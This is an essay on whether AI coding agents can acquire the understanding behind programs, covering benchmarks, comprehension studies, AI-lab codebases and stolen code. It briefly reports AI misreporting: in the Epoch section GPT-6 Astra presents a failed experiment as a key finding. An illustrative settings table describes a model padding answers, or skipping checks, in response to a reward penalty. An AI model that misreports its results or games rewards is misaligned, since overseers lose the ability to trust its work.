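Recent work on factoring large numbers is a closer example of strangers extending a program. RSA, a widely used encryption method, is secure because it is hard to find the two primes whose product is a given large number. The public record for an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com, Eric Lu of the company Cognition reached 862 bits on September 3, 2026, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits sixteen days later. Both used coding agents to adapt existing open-source software to run on graphics processors.

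In this case, most of the theory was already public. Mathematicians have published the methods for factoring such numbers in detail, so an agent could learn what the software was for and why it worked without consulting whoever wrote it. The result is also trivial to check by multiplying the two primes together, so an agent that misunderstood the code would have found out. Someone who takes over a payroll program can't rely on having a published theory or such an easy check.

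### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has measured how often its agents finish tasks that its own researchers give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, contains the estimates, which EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes:

| Time a person would need | Finished without help, March | Finished without help, October |
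|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they hand over to the agents, so the rise doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone. The figures exclude successes in which a person intervened, which makes them more useful here than most. Gear Live (2026), citing an earlier OpenAI post, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention.

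From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks where they had to watch training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those where they had to write code to serve finished models to users. This may be because problems in training runs have familiar symptoms, while new serving code has to fit a large system that OpenAI's engineers designed for their own reasons. But serving code may also just be harder to write, and these figures don't show which explanation is right.

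Even when a model succeeds without help, a person has chosen the task and described it. In an earlier post, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### Work at Epoch

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, graded models on its own staff's work by the standards it applies to employees. In October, the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples.

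Two of the failures bear on Naur's argument. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented this as a key finding about the models, having carried out the procedure without seeing its purpose. In another task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's charts but still drew a cluttered one, while Epoch's designer drew a simple one. The model had the examples but missed the resemblance, much as group B missed the facilities in group A's compiler.

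The models are improving. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. But in November 2026, Hong tested six models and found that none met the employee standard (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Most of the tasks aren't programming, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a model can acquire the theory of a program.

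### One change after another

A single successful change doesn't show that an agent understands a program's design, because a patch that ignores the design can work just as well. The difference appears after many changes, so SlopCodeBench, a 2026 benchmark by Orlanski and colleagues, has agents extend the same program repeatedly.

Jackson and Meng report that the code became less balanced and less modular at each step. Their evidence is a rising Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if all of a program's functions are alike and approaches 1 as a few functions dominate. If we compared functions by length, for example, four functions of 10 lines each would give 0, while three of 5 lines and one of 25 would give 0.375. A program changes in roughly this way when someone keeps adding exceptions in one place instead of finding the right place for each.

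Naur would have predicted this. Missing history can't explain it, since the agents had written the earlier versions themselves. Either they had no theory of the program that lasted from one step to the next, or they had one and didn't use it. But Lehman thought that people's programs also grow more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. To show that agents do worse, researchers would have to give people the same series of changes. An agent might also keep a program in better order if someone regularly told it to clean up the code, as Sumner did in several rounds on Bun.

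In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested what agents add when a person already has the theory. It asked 16 developers to do a total of 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use it. One developer quoted by Jackson and Meng said that the AI had made "weird changes in other parts of the code", which took time to find and remove.

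That result is now out of date. METR tried to repeat the trial with better tools and reported in February 2026 that AI was probably speeding developers up by then. METR couldn't measure by how much, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. The 2025 trial was also a hard test for the models because the developers had known the code for years. A newcomer to the same projects would have had less to lose by relying on an agent.

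### What an agent can't find in the files

Models now do best on the part of Naur's account about how a program corresponds to the world. Recognizing an airline reservation in code takes knowledge of airlines, and models have plenty. They could probably also work out what "N4" means from the wholesaler's files. Goedecke finds agents reliable on ordinary kinds of program, which are common in their training data, but can believe they would struggle with something "truly weird".

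AI models do less well at explaining why a program is the way it is. A model can give sound general reasons for keeping differences between borrowers in a table, but the programmers may have had other reasons. If nobody wrote those down, a better model can only make a better guess.

An agent's ability to meet new demands is the hardest to judge. An agent that knows about libraries may well notice that a care home borrows like a school. The files often don't show what the council would want in a doubtful case, although the agent can ask anyone still there who knows. But with the cluttered chart and the lopsided programs in SlopCodeBench, the agents had all the information they needed and still didn't make the new work fit the old. Better models could overcome this weakness, but they couldn't recover the lost reasons.

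## Who understands code that AI has written?

Naur described programs whose authors had understood them and then left. With coding agents, a program can go into use and work well without any person ever having formed a theory of it. Such a program is in much the same state as the ones Naur called dead, even though its whole team is still in place.

Suppose Ben asks an agent to make the library's program send its reminders as text messages. The agent changes eleven files, the tests pass, and Ben approves the change after trying it on his phone. A month later, some borrowers start getting two messages about every book. A colleague would normally ask the author where to look, but Ben is the author on record and he doesn't know.

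### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

Technical debt refers to shortcuts in code that save time now but make later changes harder. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, adds two other kinds. She defines cognitive debt as the erosion of a team's shared understanding of its software over time. Intent debt is the lack of a written record of the goals, constraints and reasons that people and AI agents need to change the software safely.

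| | Where it is found | Example from the library program |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt | In the code | Exceptions for staff in both the fines and the due dates |
| Cognitive debt | In people | Nobody can explain how the program decides to send a reminder |
| Intent debt | In documents and other records | No file mentions that the card types have to match the council's bylaw |

A program can have one kind of debt without the others. For example, an agent may write tidy, well-tested code that nobody on the team understands. Storey expects AI to reduce technical debt, because it can clean up code and write tests, but she expects the other two kinds to grow. She also thinks the different kinds make each other worse. A newcomer can't form an accurate picture of a program if nobody recorded its purpose, and people who don't understand a program make poor changes to it.

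Storey's example is a team of students building a product in an entrepreneurship course. By the seventh or eighth week, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else, and they blamed messy code. When Storey met with them, she found that nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together. She first told the story in a February 2026 blog post, as a case of cognitive debt. The March version adds that the students hadn't written down their reasons. She doesn't say how much of the code AI had written, and she acknowledges that the code may have been messy too. Students in a hurry had this kind of trouble long before AI, so the story is useful as an illustration of cognitive debt but weaker as evidence of what caused the team's problem.

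In a second post, Storey described cognitive debt as the gap between a system's changing structure and the team's shared understanding of it. By that definition, the debt grows with every feature that nobody studies, even if nobody will ever need to. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as the gap between the understanding people have and the understanding their present or future work requires. The narrower definition seems more useful, because no team understands everything about a large program.

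### A theory that nobody built

Ginac proposes another term, epistemological debt, for the share of a system's behavior that none of its maintainers can currently explain. The debt can arise in two ways, only one of which resembles the loss Naur described.

In what Ginac calls non-construction, someone who doesn't know the system hands the work to an agent and so never forms a theory of the result. Ben did this with the text messages. This can happen to experienced programmers too, since someone with twenty years of experience who joined the project last month doesn't know the system either.

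The other, divergence, affects people who do know the system. In Ginac's example, an engineer designed the part of a payment service that retries failed payments. Each payment carries a key, and her code rejects any key it has seen before, so that nobody pays twice. Over six months, agents rework the code around hers, and she reviews and approves every change. Then customers complain about duplicate charges. She still understands the system as she built it, so she looks first at her check, but it works correctly. One of the changes had moved the step that creates the key, so each retry now gets a new key, which her check accepts.

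Ginac argues that neither of Naur's remedies, consulting the original team or starting afresh, works for AI-written code. There may be nobody to consult, and if an agent does the rewriting, the team gets new code but still has no theory. Storey is more hopeful, and suggests that a team can rebuild its understanding by having an agent reimplement a feature with different tests or a new design. How much the team learns probably depends on how much it takes part. Ben learns nothing if he just tells the agent to rewrite the text-message feature, but he will learn a good part of what he needs if he first has to decide what should happen when two books are due on the same day.

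Ginac presents all this as a framework and hasn't tested it, but the framework makes a testable prediction that teams relying heavily on AI will notice an unfamiliar failure as quickly as other teams but take longer to find its cause. So far, researchers have experimental evidence only for non-construction.

### Finding errors in your own code

Oertel and colleagues ran the most direct test. Their 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers. Each wrote one small piece of Java code by hand, produced another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third task. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked participants to find them. Participants didn't know about this test beforehand.

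| | Code they had written | Code they had generated | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

Participants finished about 20% faster with code they had written themselves and found about 11% more of the errors. They also did much better with code they had generated with AI than with code they had never seen, which suggests that writing prompts and checking the results gives people a partial understanding of the code.

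It is less clear whether this was a bad trade. Participants needed about 14.5 minutes to produce a solution with the AI and nearly 25 without it, so they saved ten minutes and later lost thirty seconds. But they also missed more errors, and in a real program one missed error can easily take more than ten minutes to deal with. Those who copied the task description into the chat and used the answer unchanged did worst. One participant, who checked his solution only superficially, said he was leaving that problem for later.

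Each task involved a single function of perhaps a few dozen lines, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well people understand a whole program's design. Memory also explains part of the result. Participants said they found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the generated code. Programmers forget their own code, so this advantage may shrink after a year. The AI was Qwen3-32B, a small model run on the university's own computers. In all ten of the researchers' trials, it failed one of the tasks on the first attempt. Participants may have learned something by correcting it. They would lose that chance with a better model, but Oertel and colleagues point out that its code might also be closer to what people expect and therefore easier to follow.

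### Working with an agent

People who use an agent do even less of the writing. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of tic-tac-toe on a larger board. Half had an agent that edited their files directly, and the other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic snippets.

The agent's users finished faster and more accurately, but did much worse on questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what a given piece was for. Students who had approved the agent's changes file by file scored higher than those who had accepted changes automatically, but still scored below the chatbot group's average. That supports Ginac's view that reviewing a change is a poor substitute for working it out, although the groups were small and the careful reviewers had known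 more to begin with.

On one type of question, the agent's users were not clearly worse. Balepur and colleagues showed students a piece of their code and asked how the website would behave if that piece were different. Predicting this behavior is closer to what Naur cared about than remembering a function's name.

All the students then had to add features to their games with only the chatbot to help, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent's users had better code to start from, but when Balepur and colleagues compared students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. Well-written code therefore made up for some of the missing understanding, at least in a program this small.

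### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied knowledge that a programmer can take from one program to the next. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI chat, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%.

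The averages hide large differences between ways of using the AI:

| What participants did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
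| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups had only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little, and the people who asked for explanations may simply have been more eager to learn. But the pattern makes sense and matches students' accounts of their projects. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) cites Ahmad's study of 621 diaries by 207 students. Some students accepted code as a black box or didn't check it, while others used AI to understand their programs better. The review concludes that how often people use AI is a poor guide to how much they understand.

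### Studies that found little difference

*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, by Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues, reports on a study of 21 people who worked with and without AI. Oertel and colleagues report that the study found no major difference in comprehension between the two conditions. But Tavantzis and colleagues cite it in support of the worry that people lose understanding when they use AI, because the participants who let the AI lead did well with its help but had trouble explaining their solutions or applying them elsewhere. Both accounts can be true if only some participants relied on the AI this much. A study of 21 people could also easily miss a moderate difference.

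*Echoes of AI* (2025), a larger experiment, tested whether code written with AI causes trouble for the next programmer. Of its 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. Some wrote programs with or without AI assistance, and others then extended these programs without AI. The second group took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the original developer had used AI. This is consistent with the experiments on people's own code, because a successor starts without the author's theory in either case. It may matter little to her whether the author ever had one, unless she would have asked the author something. The assistants of 2025 also left much more of the work to people than agents do now.

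Tavantzis and colleagues looked for signs of the problem in 76 articles and posts, mostly by practitioners. These describe developers who can't explain code they have merged, engineers who avoid parts of a system they no longer trust, and repairs that take four hours instead of ten minutes. The accounts show what programmers worry about, but they don't show how often it happens, because enthusiasts and skeptics write more posts than other people do and many of the posts were responding to Storey. Most of the proposed remedies are old, such as pair programming and smaller changes. One of the few new ones is to configure an agent to quiz developers about generated code and block the change until they can explain it.

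### Does anyone need to understand it?

Storey accepts that developers have always used libraries and copied snippets that they only half understood. In a large system, each person knows a part, and this works as long as the team as a whole knows enough. She thinks AI has changed how fast the gap between the code and the team's understanding can grow, and made it harder to notice. Some of her readers replied that clear specifications and proper reviews would prevent the problem. She agrees in principle, but says that incentives are shifting now that producing code takes so little effort, and that even disciplined teams have to work deliberately to keep their understanding current.

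A more serious objection is that the AI can explain the code whenever someone needs an explanation. Agents are good at working out how a program behaves, and some of Oertel and colleagues' participants already use AI to understand code. If an agent can show Ben in ten minutes why borrowers get two messages, he has lost only ten minutes by not knowing. But the agent can't tell him whether the library meant to send one message per book or one per borrower unless somebody wrote that down. An explanation can also be wrong in a way that a person who knew the system would notice. Ginac recounts Amazon's explanation of a March 2026 outage, in which an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

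People may also stop needing to know the details, as most programmers never look at the machine instructions that a compiler produces. But a compiler starts from source code that specifies exactly what the program should do, which people keep and edit. A prompt leaves most of the decisions open, and giving an agent the same prompt again may produce a different program. If agents are going to maintain code that no person reads, there must be another record of what the program is for, such as a specification or a thorough set of tests.

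Some teams already work this way. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) has an AI fix each bug and then reruns the tests. According to the study, this bypasses the debt and makes the team more dependent on AI. Still, the debt does little harm if it never comes due, and the arrangement may work for years for a program with good tests and a clear purpose. Intent debt is the greater danger in that case because, as Storey notes, a lost reason can be impossible to recover.

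### When a laboratory's model writes its code

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. The Decoder quotes an employee who hadn't written any code for about five months.

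These figures don't measure who understands the code. An engineer may understand code that Claude wrote if she planned the change in detail, argued with Claude about the design and read every line, but this would take a lot of time. In the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, she would have to read more than six times as much code each day as a typical engineer merged in 2024.

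Nobody has published a study of what such a company loses when an engineer leaves. She presumably has less detailed knowledge of the code to take with her, and some of it may be out of date, like the payment engineer's. But she also knows what the software is for, which approaches the team tried and dropped, and what the agents tend to get wrong. This is mostly knowledge of the reasons behind the code, which developers had trouble recovering even when people wrote all of it. So the company might lose less knowledge than it used to but have more trouble replacing it.

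An engineer who works with an AI agent may leave more of her reasons in writing than before, because she has to type out instructions and corrections that she would once have kept in her head. If the company saves the session logs, her successor can see what she asked for, what the agent tried and why she rejected its first attempt. Keeping the logs would prevent much of the loss described by one practitioner, quoted by Tavantzis and colleagues, who complains that the knowledge in an AI session is gone when the session ends.

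But prompts often leave out the reasons. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, 79% of the prompts to the agent just copied the task's requirements. Students doing an exercise have few reasons of their own to add, so engineers may include more. Session logs also record things in the order they came up, which Parnas and Clements complained about in documentation. This matters less if an agent searches the logs.

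The model probably keeps very little understanding of the code it writes. Claude is unfamiliar with code it wrote last week unless Anthropic has since trained it on that code or on the logs. But it has the same habits it had when it wrote the code, which may help it guess what it was trying to do.

The staff may come to depend on the model more than the code it writes depends on any one of them. An engineer who knew her code well could repair it with only a text editor. If her successors have only ever changed it through Claude, they would have to learn the code from scratch before they could do the same.

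## How much of an AI laboratory's know-how is in its codebase?

An AI laboratory's codebase contains nearly all the choices behind its latest model, including the exact value of each setting. It usually contains much less about what the researchers tried and rejected, why they chose each value, which results they distrust, and what they do when a training run goes wrong. A few open projects have published both their code and an account of the work, so outsiders can compare the two to see what the code leaves out.

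### What such a codebase contains

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of text, the training program works out how bad the predictions were, a figure known as the loss, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce it. For a large model this takes weeks on hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs). Further training then turns the result into an assistant or a coding agent. The code for all this has roughly seven parts:

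| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Training code | Makes the predictions, adjusts the weights and divides the work among the GPUs |
| Data preparation | Collects text, removes duplicates and poor material, and turns the rest into tokens |
| Reinforcement-learning tasks | Give the model problems, such as repairing a program, and reward good answers |
| Evaluations | Put the same questions to each version of the model so that researchers can compare them |
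| Serving software | Runs the finished model for its users as quickly and cheaply as possible |
| Cluster tools | Share out the machines, detect failures and restart interrupted runs |
| Configuration files | Set the values for one particular run, such as the model's size and the mix of text |

Cluster tools matter because a run on more GPUs is more likely to suffer a hardware failure, as Meta (2024) points out when describing its own systems.

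Laboratories usually keep the training text and the weights outside the codebase because they take up so much space. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the company used about 24 terabytes of data to train its small open model SmolLM3. Someone with only a laboratory's code might see a dataset's name and know as little about its contents as the wholesaler's new programmer knew about "N4".

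Much of the training code may be familiar to outsiders. Hugging Face compares four public programs for training large models, with 7,000 to 94,000 lines of core code. It adds that Thinking Machines Lab built its training software from a copy of the smallest, TorchTitan. An experienced outsider could recognize much of a codebase like that without help.

### A small part learns, and everything affects it

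*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, suggests that a mature machine-learning system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. In a system under active development, lines of configuration can far outnumber lines of ordinary code, and engineers often treat the configuration as an afterthought.

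"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" calls the debt hidden because it comes from the way the parts of a system affect one another, so nobody can find it by inspecting the code piece by piece. The paper's best-known principle is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If a team changes one input to a model, the model may come to rely more or less on all the others. Changing the learning settings, the choice of data or almost anything else can have the same effect.

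This makes it much harder to divide the system into separate modules, as Parnas and Clements recommended. In the library's program, someone can raise the daily fine without affecting the length of loans. But if a laboratory doubles the share of program code in its training text, the model may get worse at history, and the best learning settings may change too. The files don't show how far these effects extend.

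Sculley and colleagues also noticed that researchers often test an idea by adding an optional branch to the main program, and that many of these branches stay there after the test. So a codebase contains some of the ideas the team rejected, but a reader may not be able to tell an abandoned branch from one the team rarely needs. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code of this kind behaved unexpectedly.

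The 5% is only a rough guide, because the paper draws on its authors' experience, gives no measurements, and predates large language models. But Hugging Face's methods support the point about interactions. Its researchers change one thing at a time, then test the successful changes together because they may not combine well.

### OPT-175B and its logbook

In 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model about the same size as OpenAI's GPT-3, with the training code and a logbook of the engineers' daily work. Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the notes would help other researchers build on the work. The logbook has 114 pages, according to the reference page *OPT-175B*, and the training run lasted from November 5, 2021 to January 6, 2022, although the engineers had calculated that it would take 33 days.

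*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the planned schedule for the model's learning rate, which controls how far the program adjusts the weights at each step. The rate was supposed to rise over the first 2,000 steps and then decline steadily to a tenth of its peak. In practice, the loss sometimes shot up, and the engineers had to lower the rate by hand and restart from an earlier saved copy of the model.

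They also learned which copy to choose. The program multiplied very small numbers by a scaling factor so they wouldn't be rounded to zero, and this factor tended to collapse when a run was about to fail. So they looked for a copy where the factor was still at least 1 and the signals in the model's last layer would then shrink instead of growing without limit. The code contains the restart function, but an engineer with only that function would have to discover this rule during a failing run.

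Hardware failures forced at least 35 more restarts by hand, and the engineers replaced over 100 machines in two months.

Susan Zhang, who worked on the model, described the months before the main run in a talk. Unofficial notes by Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, mention about ten false starts in the first month, many of which ended with a return to an earlier setting. The team made most choices by debate rather than through a formal series of experiments. In an abstract for the MLSys Seminar, Zhang wrote that the process looks "rather haphazard" because nobody had enough computing time to test every choice.

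There was limited understanding to lose, because Zhang and colleagues took most of their settings from GPT-3's published description. They would often have chosen a value because it had worked for OpenAI.

### What Hugging Face's account adds

Hugging Face published the code and settings for SmolLM3, along with a long account of how it made the model. The main training run used 384 GPUs for about a month. The researchers also ran more than 100 trials, each a short training run to test a particular choice. The trials and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 58% as much as the main run. The final settings include only the options that won these trials.

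The two projects' written accounts explain several choices that would puzzle someone who had only the settings:

| Project | What the settings show | What the account adds |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | The program adjusts the weights by a method called AdamW | Engineers tried a simpler method during the run, but progress stalled and they switched back |
| OPT-175B | The training text includes only some parts of a public collection, the Pile | Some of the other parts had made training unstable in a smaller model |
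| SmolLM3 | 10% of the text is program code | 25% made the model worse on English tests, and 10% did no better on them than none, but the team wanted a model that could write code |
| SmolLM3 | 3% of the text is mathematics | The team had only 54 billion tokens of it, and a larger share would have meant repeating it more than five times |
| SmolLM3 | A setting for handling long texts is 5 million | 10 million worked slightly better on long texts but worse on some short tasks |

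The 3% share for mathematics depended on how much text the team had, so a team with ten times as much should probably reconsider it. A reader who didn't know this might reasonably assume that 3% was the best value in a series of trials and keep it for years.

The account also identifies results to distrust. HELMET, a test of how well models handle long texts, gave different scores to models whose training differed only in its random numbers. A new team that found old HELMET scores in the laboratory's files might draw conclusions from them that the original researchers knew to avoid.

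None of this was hard to write down once somebody decided to, so it doesn't support the strong claim. But few teams publish this much. Tunstall, a Hugging Face researcher, remarks in the abstract for the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

Written accounts also contain mistakes. Hugging Face describes its standard trial as using 45 billion tokens, but the settings it prints for that trial give a different figure:

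```
8 GPUs × 16 rounds × 3 sequences × 4,096 tokens = 1.57 million tokens per step
1.57 million × 20,000 steps = 31.5 billion tokens
```

At the speed Hugging Face reports, a trial of a day and a half would process about 44 billion tokens, so probably the prose is right and the settings belong to a shorter version. A member of the team could presumably clear this up in a minute.

### A configuration file, line by line

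Suppose that a laboratory's files include these eight settings, which are invented but typical:

```
code_share: 0.12
learning_rate: 0.00015
clip_gradients_at: 0.4
skip_batches: 41200-41450
exclude_source: forum_archive_b
save_every_steps: 250
ignore_test: logic_2
length_penalty: 0.02
```

A reader who knows the field can infer a lot from them:

| Setting | What a reader can infer | What only the team knows |
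|---|---|---|
| `code_share` | 12% of the training text is program code | 20% hurt the model's English, and nobody tried anything in between |
| `learning_rate` | The value is ordinary for a large model | Somebody copied it from a published model and nobody tested another |
| `clip_gradients_at` | This limits how far one batch can move the weights, and it is stricter than the usual 1.0, so training was probably unstable | The instability came from a fault that the team has since repaired |
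| `skip_batches` | Something went wrong at this point in the run | A machine was broken and the text was fine |
| `exclude_source` | The team decided against using this archive | The text was useful, but the forum's owner objected |
| `save_every_steps` | The program saves a copy of the model every 250 steps | The old machines failed twice a day, and the new ones rarely do |
| `ignore_test` | The team leaves this test out when it compares models | Its scores vary by several points between identical runs |
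| `length_penalty` | During reinforcement learning, the model loses reward for long answers | Without the penalty it padded its answers, and at 0.05 it stopped checking its work |

Three of these settings are left over from problems that no longer exist. A new team that keeps all three will get a working model but will train it more cautiously than necessary. If the team removes all three, it might see no harm and then remove the length penalty too, which the model still needs.

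The team can find out some of this by experiment. Hugging Face's standard trial takes a day and a half on eight GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. With eight numerical settings and three possible values for each, changing one setting at a time takes 17 trials and about 4,900 GPU-hours, which is manageable. But if the settings affect one another, as Sculley and colleagues would expect, a complete test has to try every combination. That takes 6,561 trials and 1.9 million GPU-hours, nearly seven times as much as the main run of SmolLM3.

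In practice, nobody needs to test every combination, because a good researcher would guess which ones matter. A more serious limitation is that small trials don't reliably predict the full run. Hugging Face found that a change that does harm in a small trial will almost certainly do harm in the full run, but one that helps in the trial may not help in the full run. Zhang reported that many of OPT's worst problems were hard to reproduce in smaller models, so a new team might not see what the clipping limit was for until it was weeks into an expensive run. The team also couldn't learn from any experiment that the forum's owner had objected.

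### Faults that nobody notices

Faults in training code can be much harder to notice than faults in the library's program. If that program charged for ten days when a book was nine days late, a borrower would soon complain. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) distinguishes crash bugs, which cause an obvious failure, from silent bugs, which make a program behave incorrectly without an error message.

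Training code is prone to silent bugs because the program keeps adjusting the weights to reduce the loss even if another part of the code is wrong. The resulting model often works, but less well than it should. Nobody knows exactly how good the model ought to be, so there is no correct result to compare it with.

SmolLM3 was too large to train on a single GPU, so the training program split its layers between two. Each half should have started from its own random numbers, but a fault gave both halves the same ones. The loss fell smoothly, and the logs showed nothing unusual. After about a trillion tokens, the researchers noticed that the model was doing worse on benchmarks than their previous model had at the same stage, even though the previous one was little more than half the size. They fixed the fault with a few lines of code and restarted the run from the beginning.

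*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar fault in Megatron-LM, one of the most widely used training programs. When the program split a model across GPUs, it looked up the wrong numbers for some of the words. The loss took 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to differ by 3% from that of a correct version. Developers typically treat a difference of a few percent as a sign of a fault, so they could easily have missed this one in a short test.

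Many of these faults are in the code around the model. *torchtest2* (2026) describes a tool that checks a model before training, and its evaluation included two collections of real faults. The tool could not have caught 6 of the 9 silent faults in one collection or 15 of the 18 in the other, because most of them were in places such as data loading or communication between GPUs. The samples are small, but they suggest that understanding the model itself, which is often similar to published ones, isn't enough to keep a training system working.

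When code fails silently, it is harder to notice that a team doesn't understand it. If a new team misreads a setting in a payroll program, someone gets the wrong pay and complains. If it misreads one in a training program, it may get a slightly worse model and blame the data, or never realize that anything is wrong. People who have worked on a system for years have a sense of what to expect from it. When SmolLM3's loss curve looked noisier than usual after a change to the data loading, the researchers remembered a shuffling fault from a few years earlier, checked for the same kind of problem, and found it.

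Public information can replace some of this experience. Many developers publish their models' benchmark scores, and some release loss curves or copies of the model saved during training. A new team can train a model of similar size and check whether it performs as well at the same stage of training. Hugging Face recommends asking the developers of open models for these saved copies, because its own comparison depended on them.

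Loss curves are less useful for this than benchmarks. A model trained on Wikipedia has a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages, because the next token is easier to predict, but it isn't necessarily more capable. Losses also aren't directly comparable between models that divide text into tokens differently. And a laboratory's most advanced model may have no public equivalent close enough to compare it with.

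A disappointing benchmark score also doesn't show where the fault is. Hugging Face's researchers found the fault in their code within a day because they had already tested nearly everything else that was new, so the splitting of layers was the most likely cause. A team that took over the same code without knowing what its authors had tested would have had to consider many more possible causes.

Better tools can make up for part of this disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues' system runs a small version of the model for one step, both on many GPUs and on a single one, and compares the intermediate results. It first measures how much the single-GPU results change when the inputs change slightly, so that it can tell faults from harmless rounding. It detected 11 known faults and three new ones in Megatron-LM. A stranger could use it without understanding why the code was written that way, if the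 single-GPU version was correct. But it finds only differences between the two versions, so it wouldn't detect a poor mix of training text if both versions used it.

### Know-how outside the code

The reasons behind a laboratory's settings may still exist elsewhere in the organization. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by the research organization RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) examine how laboratories could protect the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They conclude that these insights are found in code, documents, communications, devices and people's knowledge.

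Each of these places could hold part of the explanation for the invented settings. A document might summarize the trials that led to 12% program code. The engineers on duty probably discussed the broken machine in a group chat, and the forum owner's objection may be in an email. The scores of the unreliable test could be in a spreadsheet on somebody's laptop. Perhaps only one researcher remembers that nobody tested the learning rate. Where coding agents do much of the work, their session logs may also contain some of the reasons.

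The RAND report doesn't estimate how much know-how is in each place it lists, and the places may overlap. A training recipe may exist in code, in internal documentation and in its developers' heads. This duplication worries RAND because it gives a thief several ways to get the same insight. It also means that a laboratory may still have the recipe after its developers leave. The findings rest largely on the judgment of 20 experts, who were asked about security, not about how well a new team could work from each source.

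How much the code matters depends partly on the size of the insight. Some insights take a few sentences to explain, while others, such as a complete training system, take tens of thousands of lines of code. Nobody who left the laboratory could remember all of a system that large, so the code is indispensable. A small insight may also be entirely in the code, but as a few lines among thousands that resemble any other laboratory's. Someone who wrote the code could point to those lines immediately, while a stranger might read past them.

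## What could others do with a stolen AI codebase?

The owner of a stolen codebase still has the original, so the loss is whatever someone else can now do with the copy that they could otherwise have done only later, at greater cost, or not at all. To estimate this loss, a laboratory has to ask who has the copy and what they would use it for, because the amount of the program's theory they would need ranges from almost none to nearly all of it, depending on the use.

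It also matters whether the thieves took the weights, because anyone with a finished model's weights and the software to run them can use that model at once. Training code contains no finished model, but as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out in their RAND report, a better training method can improve every model its new owner later builds, if that owner has the computing power, data and engineers to use it.

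### Five uses of a copy

Reading the code for ideas requires the least knowledge of the program but a lot of knowledge of the field. A researcher at a rival laboratory might, for example, notice an unfamiliar way of filtering text and try it in her own training program. She doesn't need to get the stolen code working or understand how the rest of it fits together. A laboratory that has lost its code should assume that expert readers will find something they can use.

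It is harder to say how much that would be worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that competitors can sometimes work out an idea from the finished product, such as the concept of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Stealing an idea like that gains a competitor little, but outsiders can't detect some other techniques. The code may also contain abandoned ideas that look much like the successful ones, so the researcher has to test what she finds, and small trials can mislead her.

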